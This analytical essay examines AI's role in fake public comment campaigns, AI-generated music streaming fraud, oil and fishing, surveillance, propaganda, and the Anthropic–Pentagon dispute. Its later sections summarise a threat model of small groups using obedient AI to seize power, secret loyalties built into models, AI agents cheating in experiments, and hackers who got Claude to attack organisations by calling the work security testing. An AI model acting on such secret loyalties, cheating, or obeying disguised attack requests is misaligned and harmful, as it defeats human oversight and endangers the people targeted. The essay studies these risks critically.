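The rules that the air board near Los Angeles rejected in June 2025 would have affected about 10 million furnaces and water heaters. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that manufacturers would have had targets for selling electric heat pumps, starting at 30% of heater sales in 2027 and reaching 90% in 2036. They would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The air district expected the rules to eventually cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, which form smog, by 6 tons a day. It estimated that this would prevent about 2,500 early deaths and more than 10,000 new asthma cases, and save $25 billion in health costs between 2027 and 2053.

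The $25 billion comes to about $1,500 for each of the district's 17 million residents, or $55 a year, before subtracting what households would have paid for new equipment. Few people go to a board meeting over that amount. The Southern California Gas Company had far more reason to act because the rules would have reduced its gas sales, and it campaigned against them.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick to produce letters opposing them. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the gas company's parent. This does not prove that Sempra paid for the letters, and Klink did not answer when reporters asked him who did.

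CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had approached more than half a million people in its database and generated more than 20,000 messages, roughly one for every 25 people. A genuine campaign could get that response rate. But the board usually received fewer than ten comments on an item, and some of the 20,000 messages looked odd. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names.

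Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it. Three false letters are a good reason to investigate, but five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were false. Even if the five were a random sample, which is doubtful because 167 people did not answer, the true share could be from about 15% to 95%.

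Nobody has established whether CiviClick used AI in this campaign, or how. The company advertises itself as AI-powered and sells a tool that personalises messages, but Clevinger told Takemura that it had not used AI for these letters. The district's staff found the wording of the emails and the technical data attached to them suspect, but Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* acknowledges that the staff did not conclude that AI had written the emails.

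The effect on the vote is uncertain too. GovTech reported that agency insiders thought the letters had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink credited the letters with helping to defeat the rules, but he did so in a sponsored article, and consultants have an interest in advertising their successes. By his own count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. An appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings, and many of the 250 or so people who joined the board's meeting were worried about cost. But the board rejected the rules 7–5, and they would have passed if two members had changed sides, so even a weak influence could have mattered.

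### Other campaigns and a new law

CiviClick also handled emails supporting a gas pipeline in North Carolina. Two county commissioners there wrote back to people they took for constituents, and learned that those people had not sent the emails and knew nothing about them.

A San Francisco Bay Area regulator was considering a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company sent at least 85 of the letters urging the regulator to do more economic studies first. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid for them. At least ten residents told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they had never sent the emails that carried their names. In spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year.

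Chevron, a member of the council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. A caption in Green's article describes this as backing an AI campaign, but the council did not explain what the money was for, and at least some of the disputed emails dated from 2025, before the payment. The software company, Speak4, advertises its use of AI, which is evidence, but not proof, that AI wrote these letters, since an intern could have written 85 letters in a few days without it.

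In March 2026, 22 elected officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns as astroturfing, or paid campaigning disguised as spontaneous public opinion. The Sierra Club, which had supported the Los Angeles rules, reported the request in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun by mid-March. By August, officials elsewhere were reporting seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

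California's legislators acted faster than its prosecutors. They passed a law, SB 1159, without a single vote against it in the final roll calls, which LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) gives as 74–0 and 37–0. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, 15 months after the board's vote. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text, which has three main parts:

- AI systems do not count as "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's main laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking.
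- People may still use AI to take part themselves, as long as they do so about as much as an ordinary person would.
- Nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency.

The law tries to restore the kind of boundary that Ostrom found in long-lived commons by defining who may use the agency's attention and roughly how much. It does less for monitoring. It lets agencies use detection tools that an earlier law requires AI companies to provide, but those tools identify AI-made images, audio and video, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), so they will not help much in identifying AI-written letters.

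The ban also applies only to fakes made with AI. If Clevinger's denial is true, the ban would not have covered the Los Angeles letters even if every one of them was false. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that an earlier version of the bill put up barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. Legislators then added the ban and the protection for people's own use of AI. A ban on impersonating members of the public by any method would have been simpler and would not require an agency to prove what software the sender used.

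### What AI adds when fakes are already cheap

The largest known flood of fake comments on a government proposal was produced without modern AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

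Internet providers paid for about 8.5 million of the fake comments. They hired contractors to find people who supported repealing net neutrality rules, and the contractors offered gift cards and prize draws to anyone who would sign. Most of the contractors invented the consent instead, and some copied names from old marketing lists. James found no evidence that the providers knew of the fraud, though they had ignored warning signs. A 19-year-old computer science student sent 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, using software that made up names and addresses.

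The providers' campaign spent $4.2 million on its comments, or about 50 cents each, and the student spent almost nothing. Sending comments already cost so little that AI could hardly have reduced the cost, *c* in the earlier model, by enough to matter. A campaign willing to lie could already produce more comments than any agency could read.

The 2017 fakes could be detected because they resembled one another. Jeff Kao, a data scientist, found 1.3 million comments that looked different but followed one template, with software swapping in synonyms at fixed points in each sentence. Language models remove this clue because they can write each comment from scratch. Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. He sent 1,001 generated comments to a federal website collecting opinions on a change to Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes.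 They made up more than half of all the comments, and the agency accepted them until Weiss told it about them. People who tried to pick out the fakes did no better than chance.

Officials also seem willing to answer emails written by AI. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. The legislators' response rate was less than two percentage points lower for GPT-3's emails than for the students'.

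AI therefore helps disguise mass comment campaigns more than it enlarges them. It can also make the comments more substantive, which may matter more in federal rulemaking. US agencies must respond to significant arguments but don't have to count opinions, and the commission repealed its rules in 2017 without relying on the totals. An agency can answer a million identical letters quickly, but a thousand letters that each raise a different technical objection could occupy its lawyers for months. The Los Angeles board was more vulnerable to large numbers of comments, because elected members pay attention to how many voters seem angry.

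AI does not help a campaign get consent from the real people whose names it uses. The people who exposed the campaigns in California and North Carolina did so by asking the supposed senders, not by analysing the prose, and this method would work however well a letter was written. A campaign could get round this by inventing residents and having an AI agent answer their email, but an agency could then check names against the electoral roll or telephone a sample.

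The loss also extends beyond the rule in dispute. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that every comment becomes less credible as more AI comments arrive, and that the safeguards agencies introduce in response will discourage real people. The Los Angeles district is considering a system that would verify that a person sent each comment. This would make commenting harder for a retired person who struggles with online identity checks, because of a campaign that somebody else ran.

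### Songs for an audience of bots

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, took money from a shared fund, the royalties that music streaming services pay. A service such as Spotify pays a fixed percentage of its revenue into royalty pools and divides each pool according to how often people play each song. Suppose the pool is $1 million and listeners play songs 200 million times, so that each play earns half a cent. If a fraudster adds 2 million fake plays, the pool stays the same size and the fraudster receives about $9,900. Everyone else loses about 1%, which is too little to notice. A band with 20,000 real plays, for example, gets $99 instead of $100.

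The indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), includes a calculation that Smith emailed to himself in October 2017:

- 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 fake listeners, gave 1,040 listeners.
- Each listener could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays.
- At half a cent a play, they would earn $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year.

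Playing 636 songs in a day leaves about two and a quarter minutes for each, so the bots had to play short tracks, or parts of tracks, around the clock.

Smith made this calculation a year before he used any AI-generated music. Automated players generated the plays, and he paid people in the United States and abroad to register the accounts by hand, but he didn't have enough songs. A streaming service investigates if a single unknown track gets hundreds of thousands of plays a day, so he needed to spread the plays over a large catalogue.

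| Songs in the catalogue | Bot plays per song per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 661,440 |
| 100 | 6,614 |
| 10,000 | 66 |
| 200,000 | 3 |

He first tried another person's catalogue and then offered fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he turned to the head of an AI music company, who agreed the next year to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the revenue, whichever was greater. In an email, the supplier jokingly called the product "instant music". The scheme was making about $110,000 a month in mid-2019, so the supplier's 15% came to about $16,500, or between $1.65 and $16.50 a song, a price no studio could have matched.

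As in the comment campaigns, AI provided variety that made automated activity look like the work of many separate people. The evidence is much stronger in this case because Smith explained his reasons in writing. In May 2019 he told a partner that he needed enough songs to spread the plays across, because a track with too many plays "comes down".

The fraud had grown by 2023, when the bots made 80.9 million plays in one month, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That is about 2.7 million a day, four times the 2017 plan. Smith claimed in 2024 that his existing music had earned $12 million from 4 billion plays since 2019, or 0.3 cents each, less than his original estimate of half a cent. At that rate, the 80.9 million plays would have earned about $240,000.

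The response was slow. A distributor first warned Smith about suspicious plays in March 2018, and a streaming service accused him of fraud a year later. He denied everything and found other distributors. The organisation that pays American songwriters for streaming did not halt his payments until spring 2023, and prosecutors charged him in 2024. Each company saw only its own part of the fraud, and Smith could move to another whenever one became suspicious, much as the urchin buyers moved from coast to coast.

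Smith pleaded guilty to one of the three charges in March 2026. On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that Smith agreed to return $8 million, less than the $10 million in the indictment. His lawyers argued that the scheme had hardly affected any artist. They were probably right about each individual artist, since Spotify alone pays out about $10 billion a year. But almost any theft from a large enough pool has little effect on each person who shares it, which is why Hardin's herder keeps adding animals.

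### Half the uploads, few of the plays

Anyone can now use AI to make a song in seconds, without a deal with a music company. The French streaming service Deezer began counting AI-generated tracks in January 2025, when they made up about 10% of daily uploads. The share reached 18% by that April, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), and first passed 50% in June 2026. Deezer now receives almost 90,000 of these tracks a day.

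Fully AI-generated music has few listeners on Deezer. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that it accounts for 1–3% of plays and that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. On those figures, fake plays of AI tracks would make up at most about 2.5% of all plays. Deezer does not pay royalties on plays it identifies as fake, so other musicians lose money only to the fake plays it fails to detect.

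Even that share may not all be new fraud. France's national music centre studied plays from 2021, before the current song generators existed, and found that at least 1–3% of them were fake. The two sets of figures measure different things, but they give no sign that fraudsters are taking many times more money because of AI. AI has certainly multiplied the number of files that a service must store and check, however.

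Defenders have done better against AI music than against the comment campaigns. In a survey for Deezer, 97% of people who heard two AI songs and one human song could not tell which was which, but Deezer's software recognises the output of the main generators. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the company removed more than 42 million tracks from its recommendations. Since July 2026, it has also been deleting AI tracks that fraudsters use or that nobody has played for six months (Deezer, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). Another service reported removing 75 million spam tracks in a year, according to the law firm Venable (2026).

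Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it gains from making the problem look large and the software look effective. It also cannot count the AI tracks it fails to detect. But unlike a regulator, a streaming service sees every play, can withhold payment, and may delete a song without considering whether the composer is entitled to a hearing.

### More oil from the same fields

Companies can also use AI to extract more of a natural resource without deceiving anyone. Oil companies use machine learning to interpret seismic data, choose where to drill, adjust pumps and predict breakdowns. They keep the revenue from any extra output, while the carbon dioxide it produces enters the atmosphere that everyone shares.

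The published gains are modest, and the companies themselves reported most of the figures. BP said that Apex, a simulation program that finds better settings for wells and pipes, added 30,000 barrels a day in 2017, around 1% of its production. The program relied largely on conventional physics. Adnoc, the state oil company of Abu Dhabi, reported that AI had generated $500 million in value in 2023, but it didn't publish a method that outsiders could check. It also said AI had helped it avoid emitting up to a million tonnes of carbon dioxide over two years. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2017 that digital technology of all kinds could cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10–20% and increase the amount that companies can recover by about 5%.

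In 2019 ExxonMobil and Microsoft predicted that cloud computing and data analysis would add up to 50,000 barrels a day to ExxonMobil's output in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico by 2025. If all of it were oil, burning a year's worth would release almost 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. World emissions would rise by less than that, because extra oil lowers the price and leads other producers to pump less. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus, who studied a proposed Canadian pipeline, estimated that each extra barrel raises world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. On that estimate, world emissions would rise by less than 5 million tonnes, or about 0.01% of the annual total from fossil fuels.

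ExxonMobil's Permian output has since grown by much more than 50,000 barrels a day, but the company also drilled many new wells and bought a large rival in 2024. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the growth came from the software. Measuring that would require records from similar wells with and without the software, and companies have little reason to release them.

AI also helps to find pollution. The United Nations Environment Programme uses machine learning to spot large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, in satellite images, and then alerts the government and the company concerned. It sent about 1,200 alerts in the first two years and received a substantive response to around 1% of them, a rate that had risen to about 12% by late 2025. Most alerts went without a substantive response even though plugging a leak is often cheap and companies can sell the gas they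 save, which suggests that better monitoring does not necessarily lead to action.

### Finding tuna and finding boats

The fishing industry has a better measurement. Tuna gather beneath floating objects, so crews set rafts adrift with buoys that transmit their position. Newer buoys also carry an echo sounder that estimates how much fish is underneath, which lets a captain skip the empty rafts. Wain and colleagues (2021) compared catches by French tuna boats and found that echo sounders added about 10% to the catch each time a crew set its net. If harvesting efficiency rose by the same amount under open access, the Gordon–Schaefer model predicts that the stock would eventually settle about 9% lower.

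Most of that gain comes from the sensor. The buoys don't reliably distinguish tuna from other fish, and AI can improve their estimates. Precioso and colleagues (2022) trained a model on echo-sounder readings and ocean data from more than 5,000 fishing events and raft deployments. The model scored 0.925 out of 1 at identifying rafts with more than 10 tonnes of tuna, on a measure that penalises both missed fish and false alarms. The study did not measure whether crews who used the model caught more.

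Like herring before their collapse, tuna under rafts stay easy to catch even as the stock falls. But tuna fishing is not open access, because international bodies limit catches and the number of buoys a boat may use. The buoys' echo-sounder data could also help scientists estimate how many fish are left. The effect on the stock depends on whether governments tighten the limits as the buoys improve.

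Governments first need to know which boats are fishing. Large ships usually broadcast their position by radio to avoid collisions, but many fishing boats don't carry the equipment, and crews can switch it off. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) looked for these boats in satellite radar images taken between 2017 and 2021. Radar works at night and through cloud, and metal hulls reflect it strongly. One AI model found the ships and estimated their length, and another used their size and surroundings to predict whether they were fishing. The researchers then compared the ships with the radio broadcasts and found no match for about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels.

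A boat missing from the public broadcasts may be operating legally. Many countries don't require small or medium-sized vessels to broadcast, and some track their fleets privately. Welch and colleagues (2022) found more than 55,000 suspected cases of crews switching off their broadcasts between 2017 and 2019, and concluded that some captains were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors or their position from pirates.

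Park and colleagues (2020) combined four kinds of satellite data and used an AI model to recognise trawlers working in pairs. They found more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin in North Korean waters in 2017, although United Nations sanctions prohibited foreign boats from fishing there. They estimated that the fleet's catch, which no official record had included, was about as much squid as Japan and South Korea caught combined. All these countries share the squid stock, which had been declining for years.

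The same method can show that a rule works. Raynor and colleagues (2025) examined almost 1,400 marine reserves that ban industrial fishing and found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, about a ninth of the density in unprotected coastal waters. The difference is probably partly because governments prefer to put reserves where few people fish. Even so, the finding contradicts a common belief that most strict reserves are protected in law but not in practice.

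Monitoring helps protect fish only if somebody can act on it. A radar satellite may pass over a place only once in several days, and a government still needs a patrol boat, a court and the will to offend a powerful neighbour. Still, a small island state with one patrol boat does much better knowing where to send it than searching at random. AI has probably helped enforcement more than fishing so far, because software cannot catch fish but can examine millions of square kilometres of sea that nobody used to watch.

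### The ones who get caught

A single case can prove that something is possible and show how it works. Smith's emails show more clearly than any statistical study could that AI-made songs can hide a fraud from companies looking for it. But neither his case nor the 84 cases of strain on government services can show how common such problems are, or whether they would have happened without AI.

Careless people are also more likely to be exposed. The Los Angeles campaign drew more attention because Klink boasted about it in a trade magazine. Whoever wrote the North Carolina emails used the names of real constituents, so a commissioner could write back to them. Smith emailed his business plan to himself and gave his songs randomly generated names, such as "Zygotic Washstands". A more careful operator would have avoided these mistakes, and AI makes some of them easier to avoid. Reported cases therefore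 probably understate how skilful the abuse has become, and if AI helps to hide it, cases that involve AI are the most likely to go unreported.

The opposite error also occurs. Reporters and politicians find AI more interesting than a mailing list, so they apply the AI label to campaigns that may have used little or no AI. A count of newspaper stories about AI astroturfing would combine both errors, with no way to tell which is larger.

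The satellite studies avoid this problem because radar detects clumsy and skilful crews equally well, as long as the boat is big enough. An agency could similarly check a random sample of comments in every consultation, even when nobody is suspicious. If the Los Angeles district had reached 200 randomly chosen senders, it could have estimated the share of false letters to within about seven percentage points. It would have needed to telephone or visit them, since only five of the 172 people it contacted replied.

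## Governments: surveillance, propaganda and the need for other people's help

A regulator, a court or a streaming service can stop a fraudster or a company, though often late. Fewer institutions can stop a government, so the strongest limit on its power has often been its reliance on other people. A ruler needs soldiers to clear a square, clerks to keep the files and informers to report what the neighbours say, and any of them can refuse. Of the four things AI might change, the number of people whose help an actor needs therefore matters most for governments.

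### What it took to watch East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 189,000 informers in 1989, roughly one for every 100 people, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). It also had about 91,000 full-time staff, and together the two groups made up about 1.7% of the population. At that ratio, a country the size of the United States would need almost 6 million informers and staff.

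Such a network takes decades to build. In the region around Frankfurt an der Oder, the number of informers grew from 533 in 1952 to 4,977 in 1985. Their main motive was political conviction, so the government risked losing them if they stopped believing in its cause.

The Stasi also needed people to read its informers' reports. It left behind about 111 kilometres of files, probably far more than its officers could study closely. The public is safer when a secret police force has too little time to read, although the same shortage in a court harms the public. Language models weaken that protection because they can summarise large numbers of reports, and phones and cameras already collect much of what informers used to supply.

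The East German government needed more than information to survive. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while thousands of police and soldiers stood ready. Local commanders had no clear order from Berlin and let the marchers pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

### Orders that nobody carried out

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, declared a state of emergency and held President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. They formally commanded the army, the police and the secret service. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, opposed them from the parliament building in Moscow, where tens of thousands of people gathered to defend it.

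The plotters planned to storm the building on the second night with the KGB's Alpha commandos, supported by paratroopers and police troops. Alpha's officers decided not to attack, and army commanders held back too. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day, and the coup collapsed. The officers had reasons to exaggerate their defiance afterwards, and accounts differ on whether they received a final order. But the plan failed because the plotters could not count on the people who had to carry it out.

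Refusal doesn't always work, because a ruler can look for somebody more willing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) mentions the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when US President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused, but the third official in line carried out the order. The refusals still harmed Nixon politically. After a public outcry, he had to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks, and he resigned the following August.

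A refusal can also change what people expect others to do. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose control of the AI they rely on, draws on research by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups as coordination problems. Whether a military unit obeys depends partly on whether it thinks the others will. One unit that visibly stays out can therefore lead several more to stay out, and a machine that never refuses cannot have this effect.

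### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used data from China's prefectures to study whether governments use AI to control their citizens and whether it works. A prefecture is an administrative area that usually contains a city and its surroundings. They used a database of news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They collected 28,023 contracts between security agencies, mainly the police, and companies that make facial-recognition software.

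When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases by local agencies rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases increased little before the unrest, which suggests that the agencies were reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the software reduced later unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to avoid this problem, because it affects whether people gather and officials can't control it. They used a statistical procedure to select, from 18 weather measures and their combinations, the conditions that best predicted local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether those conditions had a smaller effect on unrest in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition.

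Each additional standard deviation of past software purchases reduced the effect of favourable weather on the number of incidents by about a quarter. If favourable weather led to 20 extra incidents in a prefecture with average purchases, it would lead to about 15 in a prefecture one standard deviation above average. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half.

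Nobody controlled the weather, but prefectures chose how much software to buy, and those that bought more may have tightened their policing in other ways at the same time. The researchers tested whether a general enthusiasm for technology could explain the result by looking at facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies. It had no clear effect on unrest, so that explanation is probably wrong. But the main estimate is imprecise, and in two of its four versions it falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

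Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. The estimate concerns how strongly unrest responds to the weather, so it does not mean facial recognition cut all unrest by a quarter. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main source of China's political stability.

They also found that police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a long way from doing without police, but it suggests that AI may reduce the number of people a government needs to recruit. Companies that won security contracts after unrest also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so governments that could not develop such systems may be able to buy them.

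### A propaganda site before and after a language model

The Nazis and the Rwandan extremists each needed a radio station to reach a mass audience, but running a propaganda website takes much less. DCWeekly looked like an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian-backed network. Its operators rewrote articles from real news organisations and mixed in invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought two yachts. In September 2023 they began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite the articles.

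In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues compared the site's articles from before and after the change. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that they examined nearly 23,000 articles and that the site's output doubled. The site also covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

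This shows that AI helps working propagandists better than a laboratory test could, but the evidence comes from one site with no comparison group, and the operators might have received more money or staff at the same time. They had used the model for only about three months when the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023. The doubling is modest for a tool that can rewrite an article in seconds. Other work, such as choosing stories, may have limited the operators' output, or they may have had no use for more articles.

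More articles do not necessarily bring more readers. Another Russian campaign, Doppelganger, experimented with AI and ran fake news sites, but CyberScoop reports that Meta saw little sign of real users spreading the sites' articles on its platforms. The chatbot with a hidden message also had difficulty finding an audience.

Some propagandists exploit the people who check false stories. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes Operation Overload, which emails its own AI-generated fakes to hundreds of news and fact-checking organisations and asks them to investigate. If they publish a correction, more people hear of the fake, and the campaign floods them with work even if they publish nothing.

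### Governments as customers

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026) gives an unusually detailed official account of how a government uses language models. According to the order, US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, since 2024, and the military has had versions designed for national security work since March 2025. By January 2026, the terms of use allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and carry out some kinds of intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

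Anthropic's limits on how the military uses Claude exist only in a contract. The company cannot see that use directly or block a use that breaks the terms. AI companies publish reports about customers who misuse their products, but the reports can cover only what the companies can see, so they are more likely to expose a foreign state using an ordinary account than a government with its own secure version.

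In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. If that is right, a few people did work that would otherwise have taken a much larger team. The hackers had told Claude that it was carrying out legitimate security tests. Human recruits can be deceived too, but over several weeks they are more likely to notice that the "tests" are real attacks, and they can tell somebody.

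### How a small group might do without everyone else

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could eventually let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They do not mean the AI of 2025, when they wrote. They are concerned with systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons. The part of their argument about replacing people has five steps:

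1. Even dictators rely on many people, who can refuse to help.
2. AI will be able to do those people's work, including soldiers' work if it controls robots.
3. Governments and armies will give it that work.
4. The systems will obey one person or a small group, even when an order is illegal.
5. Nobody else will have enough force, or good enough AI, to stop them.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the AI that companies use internally, gives a similar warning about a company executive with a few trusted researchers.

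Moscow in 1991 is strong evidence that rulers need many people's help. But Davidson and colleagues also cite coups that needed very few people. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both coups succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene. A plotter with AI would therefore need only to control a small force and keep other soldiers from intervening, not replace the whole army. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Using a few robots would not change the loyalty of the remaining soldiers.

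AI can already do much of what the Stasi's readers and analysts did. Soldiers are harder to replace. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that robots must improve significantly before they can match people at all physical tasks. Drones let a country carry out some kinds of attack with fewer soldiers, but people still have to supply and repair them. Clerks and analysts are therefore likely to lose their power to refuse well before soldiers do.

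Armies are cautious about adopting AI, and Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects. Davidson and colleagues expect competition between countries to overcome this caution, especially in a war. They may be right, but if adoption is slow, courts and legislators would have time to set limits. A robot army would also be hard to introduce unnoticed.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that democracies today decline more often because elected leaders expand their own powers than because of a classic coup. A president who replaced an electoral commission's staff with obedient software would remove people who could refuse to falsify a result, without deploying any robots on the streets. Slow institutions offer less protection against this gradual approach, because each change might look like an ordinary efficiency measure and can be small enough to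 pass.

**Would AI systems refuse harmful orders?** In the die-roll experiments, AI agents complied with requests to cheat fully far more often than people did. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse illegal orders. But models may not reliably distinguish legal orders from illegal ones, and in a constitutional crisis even judges may disagree. Developers can also remove refusals. In 2025, the CDC, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to allow them. The agency had good reasons for its requests, but a government with bad reasons could ask for the same kind of change.

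A company's leaders might also build a secret loyalty to themselves into an AI system. Davidson and colleagues think this would currently be very difficult to do in a major system without anyone noticing. They fear it would become easier once AI does most of the work of developing AI, because fewer employees would be watching. Inspectors are more likely to find a secret loyalty if they can examine how the model was trained. In one test that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team without that access did not.

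**Will rivals and citizens have AI too?** Davidson and colleagues concede that a small group would still find it hard to take over if rivals and citizens had AI too. They estimate that the cost of developing the most advanced models rises by a factor of 2.5 a year, which leaves fewer companies able to compete. But the computing power needed to reach any given level falls to a third each year, so in two years a competitor could match the leader's current model with a ninth of the computing power. For now, several companies offer models of similar strength, which counts against the assumption that a small group would have much better AI than everyone else.

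The step becomes more plausible if progress suddenly accelerates. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, better software alone would produce three years of progress in four months. A company four months ahead would then have an enormous advantage. Whether progress will accelerate this way is probably the most important disagreement about the argument, and there are no past cases against which to check such a forecast.

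Equal access to AI would not make citizens as powerful as their government. A protester and a police force can use the same language model, but only the police have surveillance cameras, identity records and jail cells. In China, AI software used by police reduced unrest more where they also had more cameras. AI is more useful to groups that already have some power of their own, such as courts, newspapers and opposition parties, which can use it to search government records and expose abuses.

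All five steps have to hold. Suppose the need for helpers is certain and the other four steps are independent. If each of those four has an even chance, all five hold about 6% of the time, and if each has an 80% chance, about 41%. The steps aren't independent, though. For example, a company far ahead of its rivals would also find it easier to hide a secret loyalty, so the true chance is probably higher than these calculations give. The figures only illustrate how much the result depends on the estimate for each step, and there is little direct evidence for those estimates.

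Even if a government can never do without police altogether, it can choose the more obedient half of its officers if it needs only half as many.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that replaces its staff with AI depends on the AI's supplier, which might refuse to help, as the Soviet commandos did. The clearest test so far is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

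In autumn 2025, the US Defense Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on the military's use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence work, or might use an emergency law to force it to provide its services without the restrictions.

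Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical, since it thought Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control. It also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

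The department argued that the government, not a private company, should decide how the military uses its tools. It said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports Trump's policies, that a military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a serious argument, because an army could lose lives if it finds out in the middle of an operation that its supplier objects. The argument is weaker against restrictions that the supplier has no technical means of enforcing.

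Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation while the case continued |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Found a parallel designation unlawful |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation before it, 2–1 |

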